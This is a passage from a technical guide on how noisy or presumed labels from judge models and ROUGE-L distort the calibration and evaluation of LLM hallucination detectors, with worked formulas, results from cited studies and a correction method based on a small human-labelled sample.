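A calibrator converts a detector score into the probability that an output is correct, usually with a curve fitted to labelled examples. If the labels are presumed, the curve shows how often outputs with a given score receive the label "correct", which can differ from how often they are correct.

Let u be the chance that a correct output gets the label "false", and v the chance that a false output gets the label "correct". Suppose that neither depends on the score once we know whether the output is correct. Among outputs with a given score, a share P is correct, and a fraction 1 − u of those get the right label. The remaining share, 1 − P, is false, and a fraction v of those pass as correct. With plenty of data, the calibrator returns

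(1 − u) × P + v × (1 − P) = v + (1 − u − v) × P.

With u = 10% and v = 20%, an output that is certainly false gets 0.20, one with an even chance of being correct gets 0.55, and one that is certainly correct gets 0.90. The calibrator is right only where P = v / (u + v), which is two-thirds here. It overestimates P below that point and underestimates it above.

The ranking stays the same as long as u + v is less than 1, but rules based on the probability may fail. If the company sends staff every answer whose fitted probability of being correct is below 20%, staff will never receive one. If it lets answers skip review when that probability is at least 95%, none will qualify. Checking the average would not expose the problem, because the fitted probabilities average 71% when 73% of answers are correct.

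A company that knows u and v can undo the distortion with P = (fitted value − v) / (1 − u − v). The result is sensitive to v at the low end, where errors matter most. A fitted value of 0.25 means a 7% chance of being correct if v is 20%, but 13% if v is 15%. As with the threshold correction described earlier, a company that checks enough answers to estimate v could instead use those verified labels directly.

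The assumption that u and v don't depend on the score is doubtful for a judge model, which is more likely to pass false answers that sound plausible. Suppose 80% of the answers with low detector scores are correct, and the judge rejects 2% of the correct ones but passes 60% of the false ones. The fitted probability of correctness is then 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.90. With the constant error rates above, it would be 0.76. Shared misconceptions can make the calibrator overconfident about the answers that staff are least likely to check.

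If the company skips the judge and presumes every answer is correct, u is 0 and v is 1, so the calibrator returns 1 for every score.

### Calibrated probabilities with near-chance ranking

Accurate labels don't guarantee a useful detector either, as the earlier example of semantic entropy in *HalluScan* shows. The table gives results for all six methods in that study, which used 600 answers from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters.

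| Method | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model rates its own answer | 0.688 | 0.390 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.638 | 0.372 |
| Entailment by the source text | 0.584 | 0.368 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.527 | 0.083 |
| Judge model | 0.510 | 0.392 |
| Retrieval and entailment | 0.454 | 0.510 |

With 600 answers, semantic entropy's AUROC is hard to distinguish from chance. Its figures also use a score that the study reversed after seeing the results, subtracting it from 1 because correct answers had slightly higher entropy than false ones. The study did the same for the last two methods in the table.

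The other methods had much larger calibration errors partly because the study used their raw scores as probabilities. Most of the sample-agreement scores were between 0.1 and 0.3, far below the actual hallucination rates.

Fitting an increasing curve to verified labels would correct that, but it wouldn't change the ranking, so it couldn't make semantic entropy a good detector here. The company should choose the score that ranks answers best, then calibrate it. The calibrated probabilities may still not vary much. When *HalluScan* sorted the answers by sample agreement into eight equal groups, 73% were hallucinated in the group with the least agreement and 36% in the group with the most. A calibrator fitted to presumed labels with u = 10% and v = 20% would give 61% and 35%.

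## Evaluating a detector when the test labels are presumed too

Suppose a judge model chose the earlier reference set of 1,000 answers, 100 of them false, where a 5% target gave a real false-alarm rate of 1.1%. The company then tests the detector on 1,000 new answers that the same judge has passed. If nothing else has changed, about 100 of these are also false. The detector flags about 40 of the false answers and about 10 of the 900 correct ones. The company counts all 50 as false alarms and concludes that the detector has met its 5% target, even though about 40 of them are errors that the detector was right to flag.

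The result would be 5% at any contamination rate, because the test set contains the same mixture as the reference set. The evaluation also misses the 60 false answers that went unflagged, because the judge's labels count them as correct.

### The same rule for training and testing

Many published evaluations share this weakness, including Li and colleagues' measurement of false alarms on prompts that had passed their own filter.

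Trained detectors raise the same problem. *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to score an answer using only the text of the question and answer. The training labels come from BLEURT, a learned measure of how closely an answer matches the stored one. The test counts an answer as correct if its BLEURT score is above 0.5. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers to TriviaQA, training raised the AUROC from 0.665 to 0.863. This test cannot show whether the model became better at recognising false answers or only better at predicting BLEURT scores.

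Yang and colleagues also tried other labels on TriviaQA. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.855 with ROUGE labels and 0.538 with labels from the judge model DeepSeek-V3. Their own detector, retrained for each kind of label, reached 0.892 and 0.804.

Human labels can also change which detector looks best. *HalluCounter* (Urlana, Kanumolu et al., 2025) trains classifiers that compare several answers to a question with one another and with the question. The same judge model labelled the training data and 14 of the 16 test sets. On questions from the quiz show Jeopardy, a classifier given the text of the question and answer did best on every judge-labelled test set, but one that used only entailment and contradiction scores did better on the human-labelled set. This could be chance, or the text-based classifier may have learned the judge's labelling tendencies.

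### How often presumed labels are wrong

Before choosing that judge, Urlana and colleagues had three experts label 500 answers. Matching the text of each answer against the stored answer gave the same label as the experts 69.4% of the time. Three judge models, which were also given the stored answer, gave the same labels as the experts 89.4% to 89.8% of the time.

*Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues, 2026) documents how string matching can mislabel responses. Its rule marks a response correct if the stored answer appears anywhere in it, ignoring capitalization. A short answer can therefore match part of an unrelated word, as "no" matches "know". Refusals are marked false unless they contain the stored answer. When the prompt includes a passage, a model can be marked correct for copying the right words from it without answering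 the question. The open-weight models also had to write exactly 100 tokens, even if they had already signalled the end of their answer, and a match in the text after that signal still counted as correct.

A detector can learn such quirks. Goldshtein and colleagues propose a detector that uses both the words the model considered and their probabilities. Its average AUROC was 0.791, compared with 0.721 for a detector that uses only the probabilities. Its largest gain, 12 points, came on the question set that supplied passages, where copying from a passage could get an answer marked correct. Knowing the words may well help to detect real errors, but we cannot tell from these labels how much of the gain comes from detecting them.

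The most detailed measurements come from Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. They drew 300 questions in roughly equal numbers from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts) and TruthfulQA. Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each answered all 300. One person labelled the 900 answers, looking up claims that the stored answer could not settle, and judged 401 answers false. A second person labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271 (90.3%).

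They then compared the first person's labels with automatic ones. The judges used one of two definitions of hallucination. Under the "support" definition, any claim that the stored answer does not support is a hallucination. Under the "factual" definition, a claim is a hallucination only if it contradicts the stored answer or is false in some specific detail. The percentages below are calculated from the published error counts.

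| Source of labels | Wrong labels out of 900 | False answers among those labelled correct (a) | Correct answers among those labelled false (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, tuned cut-off | 258 | 31% | 23% |
| BERTScore (similarity of meaning), tuned cut-off | 269 | 26% | 34% |
| Entailment model | 474 | 16% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4, support | 385 | 3% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4, factual | 123 | 10% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, support | 127 | 9% | 19% |
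| Claude Opus 4.7, factual | 112 | 12% | 14% |
| Llama-3-8B, factual | 286 | 35% | 16% |

The definition of hallucination made a large difference for GPT-5.4. If the stored answer is "Blue" and the model answers "Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean", the extra detail is true but unsupported, so a judge that strictly follows the support definition calls it a hallucination. When Valjakka and colleagues cut such additions, the share of correct answers that a support-based judge rejected fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. Claude Opus 4.7 made few of these mistakes under either definition.

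A company that uses a judge with the support definition would get a fairly clean reference set, since only 3% of the answers that GPT-5.4 passed were false. But GPT-5.4 passed only 122 of the 900 answers, and those probably include few long ones.

The ROUGE-L result is better than most users of the measure could expect, because Valjakka and colleagues tuned the cut-off on human labels. Their cut-offs were between 0.03 and 0.10, whereas the detector papers they survey use 0.3 or 0.5. Their models wrote fairly long answers, and ROUGE-L would have rejected many more correct ones at the usual cut-offs.

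Human labels also depend on how hallucination is defined. Valjakka and colleagues do not count "I am not sure" as a hallucination, but *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) does. In one of the latter paper's experiments, Llama-3.1-8B refused 924 of 4,150 questions, so this choice alone determined 22% of the labels.

### Label errors unrelated to the score

In the simplest case to analyse, once we know whether an output is correct or false, its label gives no further information about its detector score. Let a be the share of false outputs among those labelled correct, and b the share of correct outputs among those labelled false.

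To measure AUROC, a test compares one output labelled false with one labelled correct. There are three possibilities:

- Both labels are right, with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). The output labelled false then scores higher with probability A, the true AUROC.
- Both labels are wrong, with probability ab. The order is reversed, so the probability is 1 − A.
- One label is wrong. Both outputs are then correct or both are false, so either is equally likely to score higher.

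Adding these up and subtracting 1/2 gives

observed AUROC − 1/2 = (1 − a − b) × (A − 1/2).

If the true AUROC is 0.80, a is 5% and b is 20%, the measured AUROC is 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.725. With the error rates in the table, the same detector would appear to have an AUROC of 0.64 under ROUGE-L labels and 0.72 under GPT-5.4's factual labels. Even a perfect detector would reach only 0.73 under ROUGE-L labels. Differences between detectors shrink by the same factor, so a true advantage of three points would appear as 1.4 points under ROUGE-L labels.

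The share of passed answers that are false (a) and the share of rejected answers that are correct (b) also depend on how common false answers are. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of correct answers and passes 20% of false ones. If 27% of answers are false, a is about 8% and b about 25%, and a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 has a measured AUROC of 0.70. If only 4% are false, b rises to 75% and the same detector's measured AUROC falls to 0.57.

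At a fixed threshold, the outputs labelled correct are a mixture of correct and false ones, so

observed false-alarm rate = (1 − a) × F + a × D,

and, for the same reason, the observed detection rate is (1 − b) × D + b × F. In the running example with a clean reference set, F is 5% and D is 63.9%. With a = 5% and b = 20%, the test gives a false-alarm rate of 7.9% and a detection rate of 52%. The company might raise a threshold that was already right.

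The distortion is proportionally larger when the target false-alarm rate is low. If F is 1%, D is 37%, and 5% of the outputs labelled correct are again false, the observed false-alarm rate is 2.8%, nearly three times the real rate.

The false-alarm formula has the same form as the identity for contaminated reference sets, with a in place of e. If the same rule labels both sets, a equals e and the observed rate equals alpha, as in the judge's test above.

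### Label errors that depend on length

Label errors that depend on something the score also measures, such as answer length, can make a detector look better than it is. If the stored answer is a single word, ROUGE-L at a cut-off of 0.3 marks every answer of six or more words as wrong, even if it is correct. A detector then does well just by giving long answers high scores.

Suppose 270 of 1,000 answers are false, and half of the false answers and half of the correct ones are long. A rule labels every long answer false and labels the short ones accurately. The detector flags every long answer and no others, so its true AUROC is 0.50. The rule labels 635 answers false, of which 500 are long, and 365 correct, all of them short. Measured against these labels, the detector has an AUROC of 0.89 (counting ties as half), no false alarms, and a detection rate of 79%, although it actually flags half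 of the correct answers and half of the false ones.

Janiak and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. They tested detectors on answers that two models gave to three question sets, first with ROUGE-L labels and then with labels from GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the average AUROC over the three sets for prompts without examples. EigenScore measures how much the model's internal states vary across several samples.

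| Score | Mistral-7B, ROUGE-L labels | Mistral-7B, judge labels | Llama-3.1-8B, ROUGE-L labels | Llama-3.1-8B, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.908 | 0.644 | 0.790 | 0.643 |
| EigenScore | 0.817 | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.686 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.782 | 0.712 | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| Perplexity | 0.737 | 0.570 | 0.715 | 0.725 |

With ROUGE-L labels, answer length was a better detector than any of the published methods. With judge labels, semantic entropy was the best for both models. For Mistral-7B, EigenScore correlated with length at 0.89, compared with 0.63 for semantic entropy, which may explain why EigenScore's performance fell more when the labels changed.

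Random label errors could not have produced these results. On Mistral-7B's answers to NQ-Open, ROUGE-L labelled 7.8% correct and the judge labelled 39.0% correct. If the judge was right, at least a third of the answers that ROUGE-L labelled false were correct. The formula then limits even a perfect detector to an AUROC of 0.83, but length alone reached 0.934.

Janiak and colleagues also repeated sentences within the answers, which lengthens them without changing their content. After four repetitions, the AUROC under ROUGE-L labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964 on NQ-Open.

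The paper's headline fall of up to 45.9% is calculated relative to the lower score. Perplexity's AUROC on NQ-Open fell from 0.852 to 0.584, a drop of 31% from the original value. The check of the judge against human labels used only 200 answers, selected to include cases where the judge and ROUGE-L disagreed, so it does not measure how often the judge is wrong on ordinary answers. Of the answers that the judge labelled false, annotators marked about a quarter as correct.

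Replacing ROUGE-L with a judge reduces the length problem but doesn't remove it. The three judges that agreed best with Valjakka and colleagues' human labels were wrong on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens and 18% to 19% of complete answers of at least 96 tokens. The second human annotator also agreed somewhat less on the longest answers, which a token limit had cut off. A company can look for the problem by testing answer length as a detector. If length does nearly as well as the method being considered, the company should check the labels of some long answers before trusting the comparison.

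### An evaluation that can expose a bad reference set

To find out whether its threshold works, the company needs test labels that don't come from the rule that chose the references:

1. Fix the threshold before anyone labels the test answers.
2. Draw a random sample from all answers in current use, including those that the rule would reject.
3. Have a person label them from a reliable source, without seeing the detector's score or the judge's verdict.
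4. Report the false-alarm rate and the detection rate at the fixed threshold, overall and for each group of questions, with their margins of error.

Suppose 10% of the reference set is false, as in the opening example, and 27% of the company's answers are false. A person checks a random sample of 400 answers, which takes about 33 hours, and finds 292 correct and 108 false. The detector has flagged 3 of the correct answers and 43 of the false ones. The false-alarm rate is therefore probably between 0.4% and 3%, and the detection rate between 31% and 49%. The whole range for false alarms is below the 5% target, so the company has good reason to suspect false answers in its reference set.

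If the rate had been well above 5%, the more likely cause would be a reference set that lacks high-scoring correct answers. A rate near 5% is harder to interpret, because errors can cancel and one group's rate can be far above the average, as with the refund answers earlier. Grouping answers by length as well as topic makes sense, since labels are least reliable for long answers.

The company can also check the judge's labels against the person's on the same 400 answers and estimate a and b for its own material. This is safer than borrowing them from a study of trivia questions. Valjakka and colleagues recommend such a check on a small human-labelled set before anyone uses automatic labels as the truth. They add that the human labellers must apply the definition that the benchmark is meant to measure.

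### Correcting many judge labels with a few verified ones

A judge can label every answer cheaply but makes mistakes, while a person can label only a few. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. It starts with the judge's result for all the answers and corrects it by the average difference between person and judge on a random sample:

estimate = judge's share for all answers + (person's share − judge's share in the sample).

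Suppose the detector flags 1,150 of the company's 10,000 answers. Staff review all the flagged answers and find that 1,065 are false and 85 are correct. To calculate the detection rate, the company also needs to know how many of the 8,850 unflagged answers are false.

The judge labels 22.9% of the unflagged answers false. A person then checks a random sample of 400 of these answers and finds 20.0% false, whereas the judge labelled 24.5% of the sample false. The judge's figure is 4.5 points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate is 22.9% − 4.5% = 18.4%, or about 1,630 missed errors. The detection rate is 1,065 / (1,065 + 1,630), or 39.5%, and the false-alarm rate is 85 / (85 + 7,220), or 1.2%. Without the correction, the estimated detection rate would have been 34%.

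The margin of error depends mainly on how often the person and the judge disagree. Here they disagree on 50 of the 400 answers, 16 false ones that the judge passed and 34 correct ones that it rejected. This gives the 18.4% a margin of about 3.5 points, which puts the detection rate between 35% and 45%. The person's labels alone would have given a margin of 3.9 points, so adding the judge narrows it by only about 0.4 points.

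Reducing the judge's weight to 0.6 lowers the margin to about 3.0 points. The estimate is then the person's 20.0% plus 0.6 × (22.9% − 24.5%), or 19.0%. If the judge disagreed with the person on only 4% of the answers, roughly the rate that the best judges achieved on short answers, the margin would be about 2.1 points even without the weighting. Without a judge, the company would need to check about 1,300 answers by hand to get the same margin.

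Unlike a correction based on a and b, this method doesn't assume that the judge's errors are unrelated to the score. If the judge is wrong mostly about long answers, or about plausible ones, the random sample will reflect that on average. But the method treats the person's labels as the truth. The two annotators in the study by Valjakka and colleagues disagreed on nearly 10% of answers, so doubtful cases merit a second opinion. If the person and the judge both rely on the same outdated policy page, they will make the same mistakes, and the correction won't fix them.
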